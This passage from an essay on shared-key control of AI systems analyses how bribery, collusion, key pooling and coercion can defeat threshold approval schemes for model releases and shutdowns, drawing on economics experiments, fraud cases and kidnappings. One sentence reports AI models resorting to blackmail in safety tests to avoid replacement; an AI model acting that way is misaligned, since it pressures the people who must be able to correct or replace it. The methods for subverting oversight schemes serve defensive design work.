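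Adding two keyholders to a 3-of-3 scheme without raising the threshold therefore removes nearly all of its protection against this kind of offer. Requiring unanimity restores the protection but makes a lockout more likely (about 23% under 5-of-5, if each keyholder has a 5% chance of being unavailable). Unanimity also means that a briber who wants a refusal needs to bribe only one keyholder. People do pay for refusals. For example, Britain's National Crime Agency investigated a prisoner-led plot to derail a trial by bribing jurors.

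If two of the five keyholders would refuse any bribe, the other three are all decisive under a 3-of-5 rule, and the price goes back to 33. Under a 4-of-5 rule, one such keyholder is enough to bring the price back to 44. The threshold should therefore be high enough that a briber needs every keyholder who might accept a bribe.

### Where the trick breaks down

Dal Bó assumed that keyholders believe the briber, reasoning that a large company dealing with one legislature after another would want a reputation for keeping its promises. A criminal with one chance has no such reputation, and nobody can sue over an unpaid bribe. A keyholder who sees a one-in-five chance of not being paid would lose on average by casting the decisive vote for a promised 11. However, a briber who doesn't expect to pay can just as easily promise 100. The briber would also owe the large sums only if the act went ahead,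 and so could offer to pay them from the proceeds.

The briber also has to know how each keyholder voted. If votes are secret and the briber learns only whether the act went ahead, the cheapest reliable plan is to reward three keyholders for the outcome, which again costs about 33. The cost is the same if the briber can offer only a flat sum for each approval, a restriction Dal Bó thought realistic because complicated offers lead to disputes. A system that stops accepting approvals after the third has a similar effect, because there are no surplus approvals and the briber owes each of the three signers 11.

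Flat payments don't remove the problem, though. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* applies a related model to the union leader Jimmy Hoffa, whom an American court convicted of jury tampering in 1964. According to the paper, Hoffa seems to have tried to persuade jurors that he had already bought the jury. In the model, bribing more members than necessary makes each less likely to be decisive, so each accepts a smaller bribe. A keyholder who hears that the others have already agreed should treat that claim as part of the briber's offer.

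Finally, in the baseline model, keyholders care only about the outcome. Most people also care about their own actions, and may fear disgrace or prison even if their approval made no difference. Suppose a keyholder would need an extra payment of c to approve a bad act, whatever the result. The briber can pay four keyholders c each, so that none of them is decisive, or pay three of them 10 + c each. If c is 4, the cheaper plan costs 16. If c is 40, it costs 150. So if the threat of punishment is weak or easy to evade, bribing a quorum still costs less than buying three keyholders separately.

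Dal Bó considered a remedy that works without punishment. After hearing the briber's offers, the keyholders vote secretly on whether to require unanimity for that one decision. If all five must agree to require it, the briber can prevent this by fully compensating one of them, for 11. If three votes are enough, preventing it costs at most 33. If one vote is enough, it costs 55, but then any keyholder can veto any decision, which few organisations could accept.

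### What insiders have charged

Few documented cases involve a bribed quorum, but several recent cases suggest what it costs to bribe a single insider. In July 2025 Brazilian police arrested João Nazareno Roque, an IT worker at C&M Software, which connects smaller banks to the central bank's instant payment system, PIX. According to The Record's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft*, he told police that he had sold his login to hackers who had approached him earlier that year. Security Affairs' *IT Worker arrested for selling access in $100M PIX cyber heist* puts the price at 5,000 reais for access and 10,000 for help with a tool to divert the money. Together that is about $2,700, for a theft of about $100 million. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Use C&M Employee Credentials to Steal Over $140 Million* (2025) gives a higher loss, spread over six banks.

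The thieves had time to prepare. According to a timeline published by the regional internet registry LACNIC (2025), Roque received his instructions in May, and a company that would take in 45 million reais of the stolen money opened on 11 June. The thieves needed only one employee's access to get in, and the fraudulent transfers began at two in the morning on 30 June. One of the victims, BMP, first learned of them two hours later, when an executive at another bank asked about a transfer of 18 million reais.

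*Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) describes how hackers bribed overseas customer support agents to copy customers' records from Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange. The agents were not Coinbase employees, and nobody would have listed them among the people guarding customers' funds. Some worked in India for a contractor, TaskUs, which reportedly paid them between $500 and $700 a month. The hackers took data on more than 69,000 customers. The data was not enough to open Coinbase's vaults, but criminals used it to pose as Coinbase staff and trick customers into handing over their money. Coinbase refused to pay a $20 million ransom and put the total cost at between $180 million and $400 million.

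The third case shows how a stranger tries to make a bribe credible. In July 2025 someone claiming to represent Medusa, a ransomware group that extorts money from organisations it has hacked, wrote to the BBC's cyber correspondent, Joe Tidy. *'You'll never need to work again'* recounts how the stranger offered Tidy 15% of any ransom, then 25%, for access to his work computer, and suggested that the ransom could reach tens of millions. When Tidy asked why he should believe this, the stranger offered to deposit half a bitcoin, worth about $55,000 at the time, on a criminal forum. Tidy had told a senior editor from the start. When he stalled, the hackers bombarded his phone with login requests, and the BBC's security team cut off his access as a precaution.

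Judging by these prices, having to pay k bribes instead of one is probably a weak deterrent. Five people at Roque's price would have cost $13,500. His price was probably low because he was the one who said yes, and keyholders who knew they controlled a leading AI model would ask for much more. But a thief who paid five of them a million dollars each would still spend only about 6% of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

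Extra keyholders protect the scheme mainly because each one may report the offer. If we assume for illustration that each person approached has a 30% chance of reporting it, a briber who approaches one person goes unreported 70% of the time, one who approaches three 34% of the time, and one who approaches five 17% of the time. The risk of being reported also limits the decisive-vote trick, which saves money but requires the briber to approach at least one more person than the threshold. An organisation can make reports more likely by rewarding keyholders who come forward and not treating them as suspects.

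### A signature is also a receipt

Signatures that identify their signers should raise the price of a bribe, because keyholders have more to fear. But they also let the briber check that the keyholder did as agreed.

A threshold signature is a single signature that a quorum produces jointly. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (Boneh and Komlo, 2022) distinguishes two existing types. An accountable signature identifies everyone who took part, and no quorum can frame another. After a disastrous release, an auditor could use it to find the people who approved the release, but a briber could also use it to decide whom to pay. A private signature hides who took part from both of them. A keyholder who wants the money may still be able to prove how they voted in another way, such as with a video of the screen. Cryptographers have designed voting systems that leave voters with no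 proof of how they voted, mostly to protect them from threats.

Boneh and Komlo propose a compromise in which the signature hides the signers from the public, but someone with a secret tracing key can identify them. An auditor could then investigate without publishing the names. But whoever holds the tracing key could sell those names to the briber, so that person needs as much scrutiny as the keyholders.

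Dal Bó compared public and secret votes. Suppose the loss is still 10 units and c is now the value of keeping the post. If votes are public, only the keyholders who approved a bad act lose their posts. If votes are secret, he assumes the public can't tell who took a bribe and replaces everyone after a bad decision. A briber then has to pay three keyholders 10 + c each. With c at 4, the bribes total 42, compared with 16 under public votes. With c at 40, they total 150 under either system, but public votes have the advantage of removing the corrupt keyholders while keeping the honest ones.

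He concluded that votes should be secret unless individual accountability puts strong, well-informed pressure on voters. For a handful of professionals with reputations to lose, that favours signatures that name the signers. But colleagues and investors may matter more to them than the public, as OpenAI's directors found in November 2023. If those groups punish people who refuse to approve, publishing the votes makes approval cheaper to buy. A tracing key held outside the company could let an auditor identify the signers without telling their colleagues who held out.

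### Keys that enforce a bribe

Vote buying is usually difficult because it is a crime, a secret ballot lets the seller take the money and vote as they like, and the buyer may not pay. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) pointed out that software can weaken all three obstacles when people vote with cryptographic keys on a blockchain. Participants can use pseudonyms. Certain chips can prove to an outsider which program they are running, so a seller can show that their key is controlled by software that will vote only as agreed. A program can also release payment only when the vote appears.

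Researchers call this key encumbrance. The seller can still use the key for other purposes, such as spending their own money, but can no longer vote differently. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, built a prototype for online organisations whose token holders vote on decisions. It guarantees that a bribed voter votes as promised and gets paid, and it makes sellers hard to tell apart from other voters. Enrolling and collecting a bribe cost the seller about a third of a cent in fees. They concluded that spreading votes among many small holders can make bribery cheaper, since each holder is less likely to be decisive, and that this kind of system could make the decisive-vote offer practical at scale. They did not consider it a current threat, because a few large holders still dominated most such organisations. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *Liquefaction*,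 went further with a wallet that undermines the general assumption that one person controls each key.

In shared control of an AI system, encumbrance would provide two things that Dal Bó assumed: a briber whom keyholders can trust and a reliable record of how they voted. It works only if keyholders can create or move their keys where they like. That is much harder if an organisation issues the keys inside devices it has configured itself, although a keyholder could still lend someone the device.

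Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, in *Complete Knowledge*, propose a test that keyholders must pass before they can vote. Each must prove that they have had the key in readable form, and so can use it without restriction. In one version, a trusted chip certifies that it has shown the keyholder the key. In the other, the keyholder must solve a puzzle that can be solved in time only with cryptocurrency-mining hardware, which accepts only unencrypted input. A briber can then no longer be sure of the vote, because the seller could always use the key to vote the other way.

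The proof does not establish that the keyholder is the only person with the key. Someone who has sold a copy could pass, as could someone who intends to approve whatever the briber asks and show the result. Kelkar and colleagues also warn that a flaw in the trusted chips could let people forge the certificates. The requirement is also hard to reconcile with ordinary security practice, which favours devices that never reveal a key, even to its owner, so that nobody can copy it. An organisation with five known keyholders may do better to keep such devices and supervise how it issues them. The test suits large votes in which strangers create their own keys.

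## Do keyholders check one another or collude?

Two keyholders who trust each other may agree to share a bribe instead of reporting it, or may stop checking each other's requests because checking is tedious. Dual control relies on the assumption that the second person will restrain the first, but economists and psychologists have found little support for this in laboratory experiments.

### Pairs who profit from the same lie

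Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, had German students roll dice in pairs. The first player rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second player saw that number, then rolled another die in private and reported a number too. If the numbers matched, each player earned that number in euros; otherwise neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds and was paid for one, chosen at random. The second player was in much the same position as a second approver, who sees a colleague's claim and decides whether to confirm it.

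Honest players would match in about one round in six. The 20 pairs who played by these rules reported a match in 81.5% of rounds, and half of the second players reported one in every round. To test whether playing with a partner made people more dishonest, Weisel and Shalvi had 36 others play both roles alone. They also changed what the second player earned in some of the pairs.

| Who played, and what they earned | Rounds with a reported match |
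|---|---|
| Honest players (expected) | 16.7% |
| One person in both roles | 55% |
| A pair, each earning the matched number | 81.5% |
| A pair, the second player earning €1 for any match | 61% |
| A pair, the second player earning €1 whether or not they matched | 41.5% |

Second players who were paid a fixed euro gained nothing from a match, yet they reported matches more than twice as often as honest players would have. A keyholder with no stake in the outcome is therefore likely to check better than one who shares the profit, but may still help a colleague who asks. The first player's conduct also mattered. In five of the equal-pay pairs, the first player reported a six in all 20 rounds, and the partner matched it every time. In the other 15 pairs, only five second players reported a match in every round.

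The main result held up when Weisel and Shalvi repeated the experiment with 236 British students, and doubling the payoffs made no difference. The result looks less secure in *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), which pooled data from 10,923 participants in 123 versions of experiments where groups could profit by lying. On a scale from 0 (honesty) to 100 (the most that lying could earn), the average score was about 36. Groups whose members earned equal amounts did not lie significantly more than groups whose members could earn different amounts, and groups of three did not differ significantly from pairs.

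Leib and colleagues found that lying spreads between partners. In the dice game, pairs whose first player opened with a six scored 52 on the same scale, compared with 20 for all other pairs, and pairs lied more as the rounds went on. One of the experiments they pooled sorted people beforehand into rule followers and rule breakers. Pairs of rule followers scored about 16 and pairs of rule breakers about 41. Choosing keyholders with a record of following tiresome rules may therefore do more good than adding a third keyholder to a pair.

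### Two officials and one bribe

The dice games had no briber, and in most of them the only victim was the research budget. Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, included both a briber and a wider public in an experiment with 192 participants in Munich. They played the same game for ten rounds with the same partners:

1. A briber offers an official up to 12 units of money, and the experimenters triple whatever the briber sends.
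2. The official accepts or rejects the offer.
3. An official who accepts can deliver a favour, which costs the official 4, earns the briber 16 and costs the public 24. Or the official can keep the money and do nothing for the briber.

The "public" was other participants in some sessions and a donation to Doctors Without Borders in others. In half the versions of the game, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choices and decided again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange text messages for a minute. If that failed, the choice that was worse for the briber took effect, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

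With one official, 25% of possible deals succeeded. With two, 47% succeeded when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they split it. If the two officials had each decided independently at the one-official rate, about 6% would have succeeded (0.25 × 0.25).

Schickora's explanation is that pairs were better at pursuing their own profit. An official who thinks only about the current round would profit most by taking the bribe and doing nothing, but a briber who has been cheated may not pay again. Pairs seem to have understood this better than lone officials. They delivered the favour more often after large bribes, which encouraged the briber to keep paying well. However, the members of a pair had nothing to fear from each other, because the game gave a dissenting official a veto but no way to report a colleague.

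*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared groups with individuals in China and Germany and also found that groups were more corrupt, both in offering bribes and in taking them. Other experimenters required two people on the briber's side to agree on each payment. This rule made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Repeated contact therefore does not always encourage corruption, because it can also give partners time to settle into honest habits.

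Sharing a decision also spreads the blame. In another experiment, people were more willing to take part in bribery, which needs a partner's consent, than in embezzlement, which does not, even though the payoffs were the same. The experimenter attributed the difference to shared responsibility. Keyholders share responsibility by design, and each can assume the others would have stopped a truly bad request.

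### From students to senior officials

Most participants in these experiments were young people playing for small sums, but an executive who approves the release of an AI model is in a very different position. *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle* (Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues, 2024) tested 186 finance professionals and 222 students. Each participant decided how much money to take from 16 strangers, from nothing to all of it, once alone and once with a partner whose agreement they needed.

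They took an average of 66.8% alone and 67.7% in pairs, so the second person made practically no difference. Students took slightly more than professionals when deciding alone, but the gap disappeared after Bachler and colleagues allowed for age, sex, political views and similar differences. This is limited evidence that results from students carry over to professionals. The rules allowed people to take the money, so the game measured selfishness more than willingness to break a rule. Also, only 6% of the professionals worked in risk management, probably the job closest to a keyholder's.

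Some of the evidence suggests that real keyholders would behave better than students. Leib and colleagues found much less lying in field studies than in laboratories (about 13 on their scale, against 47), less among older people, and less when the lie hurt someone other than the experimenter. None of the tasks they pooled punished lying, whereas a keyholder can go to prison. But most participants were strangers to one another, and keyholders may work together for years and owe each other favours. In the experiments that Leib and colleagues pooled, a group could gain at most about $50 by lying, and a professional in the study by Bachler and colleagues could take at most €300, so these results are weak evidence of what people would do for millions.

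The experiments therefore cannot show how often keyholders will collude. In several of them, though, the second person's behavior depended heavily on the first's, which casts doubt on calculating the chance that both keyholders go wrong by multiplying their individual chances.

### Frauds with several culprits

The largest collection of recent cases outside the laboratory comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses*. ACFE found that the median loss was almost six times as high when three or more people committed the fraud as when one person did.

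Frauds involving collusion may be larger because conspirators can disable the controls meant to stop them, but the same figure could arise if the controls work. If a company lets one employee approve payments of up to $20,000 and requires three approvals for anything larger, lone thieves will steal small amounts and only groups will be able to steal large ones. Seniority also complicates the comparison, since owners and executives caused median losses more than nine times those of ordinary employees and may find it easier to recruit accomplices.

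To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know how many large thefts never happened because the thief could not find a partner, and collections of completed frauds don't include those cases. The ACFE figure still suggests that a scheme should not treat collusion as a minor risk just because it is uncommon. In the Carnegie Mellon collection of insider cases, about one insider in nine colluded with another.

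### Paying a checker to speak

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole modelled why a checker might stay silent. An owner employs a worker and a supervisor. The owner can see how much the worker produces, but not whether that output came from an easy job or from hard work. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof that the job was easy. The worker earns less if the owner sees this proof, so the worker can offer the supervisor a share of the extra pay to hide it. Tirole assumed the supervisor could hide proof but not forge it.

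A supervisor on a flat salary gains nothing by reporting, so even a small share of the worker's extra pay is enough to buy silence. The owner can prevent this by making a report worth at least as much to the supervisor as any bribe the worker could offer.

The same reasoning applies to a keyholder who finds a serious flaw in a request. Let G be what the requester gains if the keyholder hides the flaw, and let t be the fraction of a secret payment that reaches the keyholder after the costs and risks of concealing it. The keyholder can receive at most t × G for silence, so the reward for reporting must be at least that much. If G is 100 and t is 0.6, the reward must be at least 60.

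Additional keyholders can reduce the reward needed. If three keyholders all see the flaw and any one of them can expose it, the requester has to bribe all three to stay silent with the same 100. Only 60 reaches them, or 20 each, so an organisation can make the deal unaffordable by paying 20 to the first person to report. This works only if all three read the evidence, because a keyholder who signs without reading it has nothing to report.

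Many organisations leave people worse off for reporting a problem. The auditors who questioned the currency trader in the Secret Service's study were told to drop the matter, and a keyholder in their position would learn that reporting brings only trouble. But paying keyholders for each refusal would encourage them to refuse good requests, so the reward should depend on evidence that someone else can verify. When a release is worth billions to a developer, the organisation may also be unable to afford a reward that matches the bribe the developer could offer. It then has to make secret payments harder, or choose keyholders who care about more than money.

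### Breaking up a deal

Many panels of keyholders would work under conditions that help companies form price-fixing cartels. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists these conditions in a review of how remedies for human collusion might apply to AI systems. Collusion is easier among a few parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do, when the stakes are high, newcomers find it hard to join and outside monitoring is weak. A small committee with long terms and confidential business meets most of these conditions.

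Competition authorities break up cartels by offering leniency to the first member who confesses. The European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided its entire fine of about €1.2 billion.

Leniency works by making each keyholder worry that the other will confess. Suppose two keyholders each stand to gain 100 from approving a bad request, with a 10% chance that investigators will catch them, take back the gain and fine each of them 400. If both stay silent, each gains 50 on average (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400). Without leniency, a keyholder who confesses loses the gain and pays the fine, so neither will confess. If the first to confess gives up the 100 but pays no fine, staying silent is better only for a keyholder who thinks the other has less than a one in nine chance of confessing. A reward of more than 50 for confessing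 would make it the better choice even for a keyholder who trusted the other completely.

*Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* (Lambsdorff, 2015) includes leniency and the four-eyes principle among anti-corruption practices that critics have called costly, ineffective or even counterproductive. Leniency for conspirators who confess could backfire if one used the threat of a safe confession to make the other keep to the deal. A confession also comes too late to prevent harm if the keyholders have already released a model's weights. A waiting period between the last approval and the act would give a nervous conspirator time to confess before the harm is done.

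Rewards can also go to people outside the conspiracy. Idowu and colleagues report that paying informants a share of the fines appears to have increased the number of good tips to American financial regulators. In the ACFE's cases, employees supplied 55% of the tips, and customers and vendors supplied almost a third. An AI company should therefore let engineers and contractors, as well as keyholders, claim rewards.

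Another remedy is to choose keyholders with opposed interests, because someone who loses from a partner's lie has a reason to expose it. Many American states, for example, have election workers from both main parties handle ballots together. Leib and colleagues found that unequal pay made no reliable difference, but this does not count against the remedy. Their category covered any group whose members could earn different amounts, and a partner who earns less from a lie still has a reason to go along with it.

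Keyholders with opposed interests may still collude if one gains enough from a bad release to compensate the other, because their interests are then no longer opposed. A keyholder from a rival company might also refuse a safe release to protect that company's sales. The approval threshold should be low enough for the others to overrule one such refusal.

### Collusion for convenience

Keyholders can also collude for convenience rather than money. They may keep all their keys in one safe to avoid weekend work, or sign blank approvals before a holiday. Even if they mean well, they are agreeing to bypass the scheme. The officers who slept with the blast door open and the organisation that let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf did much the same.

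American mortgage companies did this on a large scale before 2010. Before a lender could take a home, courts in many states required a sworn statement from someone who had checked the borrower's file, and a notary was supposed to witness the signature. Jeffrey Stephan, a team leader at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed around 10,000 documents a month, roughly one per minute of the working day. The documents had the required signatures, but he had not checked most of the details, and often no notary was present. Five large lenders later agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses.

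Lax checking is attractive partly for social reasons. In experiments by Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022), people could cheat when reporting their own performance, and a leader chose whether to check the report. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and felt closer to them, but only when the cheating was not at the leader's expense. Keyholders may therefore gain colleagues' goodwill by signing quickly and lose it by asking awkward questions.

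Pooling keys can do as much damage as bribery because it removes the threshold's protection against every later attacker. Under the 3-of-3 rule considered earlier, an attacker had a one-in-8,000 chance of controlling all three keyholders. If the three keep their keys in one safe that a thief has a one-in-20 chance of opening, the thief has the same chance of getting all three keys. Blank approvals are worse still under a 3-of-5 rule, since a keyholder who holds two from colleagues can decide alone.

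Remedies for bribery work badly here because there is no secret payment to trace, and people who think they are being helpful do not feel they have anything to confess. Leib, writing about the pooled experiments, suggests zero tolerance of even small deceits, along with forgiveness for people who come forward about their own part. For keyholders, forgiveness should come first, because if they are dismissed for admitting that they shared a key, they will keep sharing keys and not report it.

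Removing the reason for the shortcut is likely to achieve more. A panel that receives fifty routine requests a day will find a way to avoid reading them, so the scheme should reserve shared approval for a few important acts and appoint enough keyholders to cover holidays and nights. Software can also rule out blank approvals. In Fernandez's design, each signature covers the record of one halt, so nobody can sign before the halt has happened, though a keyholder can still lend a colleague the key.

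## What happens when keyholders are threatened?

A keyholder who would never take a bribe or lend a colleague a key may still give in to someone who threatens to kill their family. Nobody should expect them to hold out, so the designers of a scheme have to make threats useless.

A threat works when the keyholder can do what the coercer wants, the coercer can check that the keyholder has done it, and help will come too late. Removing any one of these conditions weakens the threat, and each may need a different defence.

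### Belfast, December 2004

A gang stole £26.5 million from the headquarters of Northern Bank in Belfast in the week before Christmas 2004. The vault had two sets of combinations, so no single employee could open it. An expert quoted by the Sun Journal thought this was probably why the gang chose two officials, Kevin McMullan and Chris Ward.

The television channel Crime+Investigation gives an hour-by-hour account. At 10 pm on Sunday 19 December, three masked men arrived at Ward's home on the outskirts of Belfast. At least two of the gang guarded his parents, brother and girlfriend there for more than 24 hours, while others drove him to the home of McMullan, his supervisor, in County Down. Gang members posing as police officers had already got in and tied up McMullan and his wife, Karen. At 11.30 pm they took her away and kept her blindfolded at an unknown place until the robbery was over.

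The gang told the two men that their families would die if either refused to help or raised the alarm, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *$42 Million Bank Robbery in Northern Ireland*. Both went to work on Monday as usual. That evening Ward carried about £1 million out of the building in a sports bag and handed it over at a bus stop, which showed the gang that the men were complying and that nobody had noticed. The gang then collected the rest in a van. Police learned of the robbery after 11 pm, three hours after cameras recorded the van leaving the city.

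The second combination did not stop the robbery, because the gang coerced both men on the same night, but it meant the gang needed more people. The Sun Journal's expert estimated that each family needed at least four guards, and The Irish Times' *IRA emerged as chief suspect in #26.5m Northern Bank robbery* puts the gang at up to 20 people. At four guards a family, a vault that needed five officials would have required 20 guards plus a van driver, and any of the five households might have raised the alarm. A higher threshold therefore helps against kidnappers, but a group that can seize two homes in one night may well be able to seize three.

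Police later charged Ward with taking part in the robbery, and a court acquitted him in 2008 after prosecutors offered no further evidence. Vault records could not have shown whether he was coerced, since a terrified official and a willing accomplice would enter the same correct numbers. The bank limited its losses by replacing its banknotes with new ones in different colours, which made many of the stolen notes hard to spend, but an AI company could not invalidate stolen model weights in this way.

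### Attacks on cryptocurrency holders

Recent evidence about threats to keyholders comes mostly from cryptocurrency. The security researcher Olejnik points out in *Physical attacks on crypto holders* that someone who keeps the keys at home can move the money immediately without a bank, so an attacker only has to force a transfer. People in the industry call these crimes wrench attacks, after a cartoon in which criminals attack the victim with a five-dollar wrench instead of trying to break the encryption.

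The blockchain security company CertiK counted 41 wrench attacks in 2024 and 72 in 2025 (*2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report*). Jameson Lopp, who has kept his own log for a decade, recorded about 70 in 2025 and thinks the true total is higher (The Block's *'A record year for wrench attacks'* (2026)). The two counts for 2025 are close, but both depend on cases that became public. CertiK's next report (2026) compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

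| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 39 | 52 |
| In France | 10 | 33 |
| Elsewhere | 29 | 19 |
| Home invasions | 1 | 20 |
| Kidnappings | 12 | 16 |
| Money stolen or demanded | $10.5 million | $124.1 million |

All of the increase came from France, while attacks elsewhere fell by about a third. Some of the French increase may reflect better reporting. France's interior minister gave official totals of 45 and 77 for the same periods, a 71% rise, whereas CertiK's French count more than tripled. The money figures include unpaid ransoms and funds that police later froze.

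Academic researchers have also found that attacks go unreported. For *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (2024), Marilyne Ordekian and colleagues interviewed victims and experts and analysed news reports and online forums. The attackers ranged from organised gangs to friends and relatives. The victims included people with a lot of security experience, and many kept quiet for fear of another attack.

These figures show that criminals will target holders' relatives. In April 2026 kidnappers in Malaysia held a South Korean man for four days until his family paid about $3 million in cryptocurrency, most of which police recovered. The figures don't show whether shared control protects people, because nobody knows how many holders use it or how often criminals attack those who do.

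### Making compliance impossible

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being unable to give way can be a strength in bargaining, because it is pointless to threaten someone who cannot comply. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a keyholder cannot authorise anything alone, so threatening one keyholder cannot force an authorisation unless the coercer can also get two more approvals.

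Requiring several keyholders to act together protects them from coercion only if the coercer knows about the rule and believes it. A gang that wrongly thinks an engineer can copy a model's weights on their own may kidnap that engineer. An organisation that hides its keyholders' names should therefore still publicise how many of them must act together.

A time lock temporarily prevents a threatened keyholder from giving attackers access. In January 1876, masked men broke into the home of John Whittelsey, a cashier at a bank in Northampton, Massachusetts, and tortured him until he gave them the vault combinations. They took more than $1 million in cash and securities. Time locks, which American banks were then starting to adopt, kept anyone from opening a vault before a set hour, even with the right combination.

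Software can impose a similar wait between the last approval and the action, and CertiK recommends such delays for cryptocurrency withdrawals. But kidnappers can keep holding their hostages during the delay. The Belfast gang held its hostages for about a day, and the gang in Malaysia held its hostages for four days. A delay helps only if someone the coercer can't reach learns of the pending request and can cancel it. CertiK therefore advises that freezing funds should not depend on the threatened person alone.

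Shutting down a system should not be subject to a delay, because it may need to happen quickly. But some releases are also emergency repairs. If a company discovers a dangerous flaw in a model that hospitals use, a 48-hour wait before releasing the corrected version would force it to either keep the flawed model running or shut it down. If the company can waive the wait in an emergency, a coercer can force the keyholders to declare one. A safer exception would allow only a shutdown or a return to an earlier version that the keyholders had already approved, though that version might have the same flaw.

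A coercer may also want to prevent an action. If any one of five keyholders can stop a system, a coercer has to frighten all five to keep it running, but only one to shut it down.

### Pretending to comply

Keyholders can also deceive a coercer who cannot check what they have done. Whittelsey reportedly gave false combinations at first, but the robbers asked him to repeat them and he couldn't. A duress code makes such deception easier because it appears to work normally but secretly raises the alarm.

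Jeremy Clark and Urs Hengartner showed in *Panic Passwords* (2008) that the simplest panic password scheme, with one real code and one duress code, is easy to defeat. A coercer who knows about it can demand both codes and enter one at random, which gives a 50% chance of getting in without an alarm. They proposed systems in which so many entries work as duress codes that a coercer cannot demand them all.

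There is little evidence on whether duress codes work in practice. In 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission studied one for cash machines, a special PIN that would alert the police. It knew of no machine that had offered one, and frightened customers might have struggled to enter the code. In Belfast, an alarm that brought a police car to the wrong house could have got a hostage killed. An AI company would also need something convincing to hand over, such as the weights of a weaker model, but kidnappers could test the weights before they let anyone go.

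Cryptographers have designed elections in which a coercer cannot tell whether a voter obeyed. In *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (2005), Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson give each voter a secret credential to submit with the vote:

1. A threatened voter hands the coercer a fake credential, or votes as instructed with one. The coercer cannot tell it from a real one.
2. The system accepts the vote without complaint.
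3. Later, in a private moment, the voter votes again with the real credential.
4. During the count, the system discards votes with fake credentials without revealing whose they were.

The scheme fails if the coercer watches the voter until voting closes. It also relies on the officials who count the votes, because they share a decryption key and a coerced quorum of them could identify the fake credentials.

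A small panel also makes it harder for keyholders to disobey a coercer in secret. In an election with thousands of voters, the total reveals almost nothing about how any one person voted. But if a coercer threatens three keyholders under a 3-of-5 rule and the act doesn't go ahead, at least one of them disobeyed, and the coercer may punish all three. If the coercer has threatened only two, each can claim to have signed and say that the others refused. This works only if the signatures don't show the coercer who signed.

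### Distance and secrecy

If keyholders live in different countries, a coercer needs several teams to act at the same time and has to avoid several police forces. CertiK recommends separating keyholders this way. But a gang that holds a keyholder's child can make its demands by telephone, and keyholders who live far apart may still meet at the same conference. Keyholders in different time zones will also sometimes be asleep when an urgent request arrives.

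Keeping keyholders' names secret makes it harder for a coercer to know whom to threaten. CertiK describes criminals who combine leaked databases, tax records and social media to find a victim's address and relatives. French authorities allege that a tax official sold information about cryptocurrency investors to criminals. But colleagues usually know who the keyholders are, and public companies have to name their directors. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking who appointed the keyholders. Choosing keyholders at random shortly before each decision would give a coercer less time to find them.

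The coercer need not be human, since in safety tests several AI models have resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced.

### Orders from a government

A government can meet the same three conditions without violence. It can order a keyholder to act, send inspectors to check compliance, and count on a court challenge taking months. It can also forbid the keyholder from telling anyone.

In 2013 a US court ordered Ladar Levison, who ran the encrypted email service Lavabit, to give the FBI the private key that protected all his customers' traffic. Levison handed it over on paper, in type so small that it was practically unusable. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied an electronic copy, and he then shut down the service. Because the court had sealed the case, he could not tell his customers why. If Lavabit had used a 3-of-5 scheme, a court could have sent sealed orders to three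 keyholders and forbidden them to warn the other two.

A valid court order also counts as coercion, so calling an order coercive does not show that it is wrong. Levison had protections that a kidnapper's victim lacks, since a judge approved the order and he could appeal it, although he lost.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed over whether a company may limit what a government does with its model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military customers forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or switch it off.

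In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from military work. Alternatively, the department might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

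The government argues that using lawful authority is not coercion, and that the company was the one seeking control. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said that Anthropic's leaders had wanted officials to call them in real time for exceptions to the limits. On his account, the company would have become a keyholder in military operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies.

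In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says it cannot become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He argues that officials, unlike companies, answer to voters. His organisation, the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in a related case.

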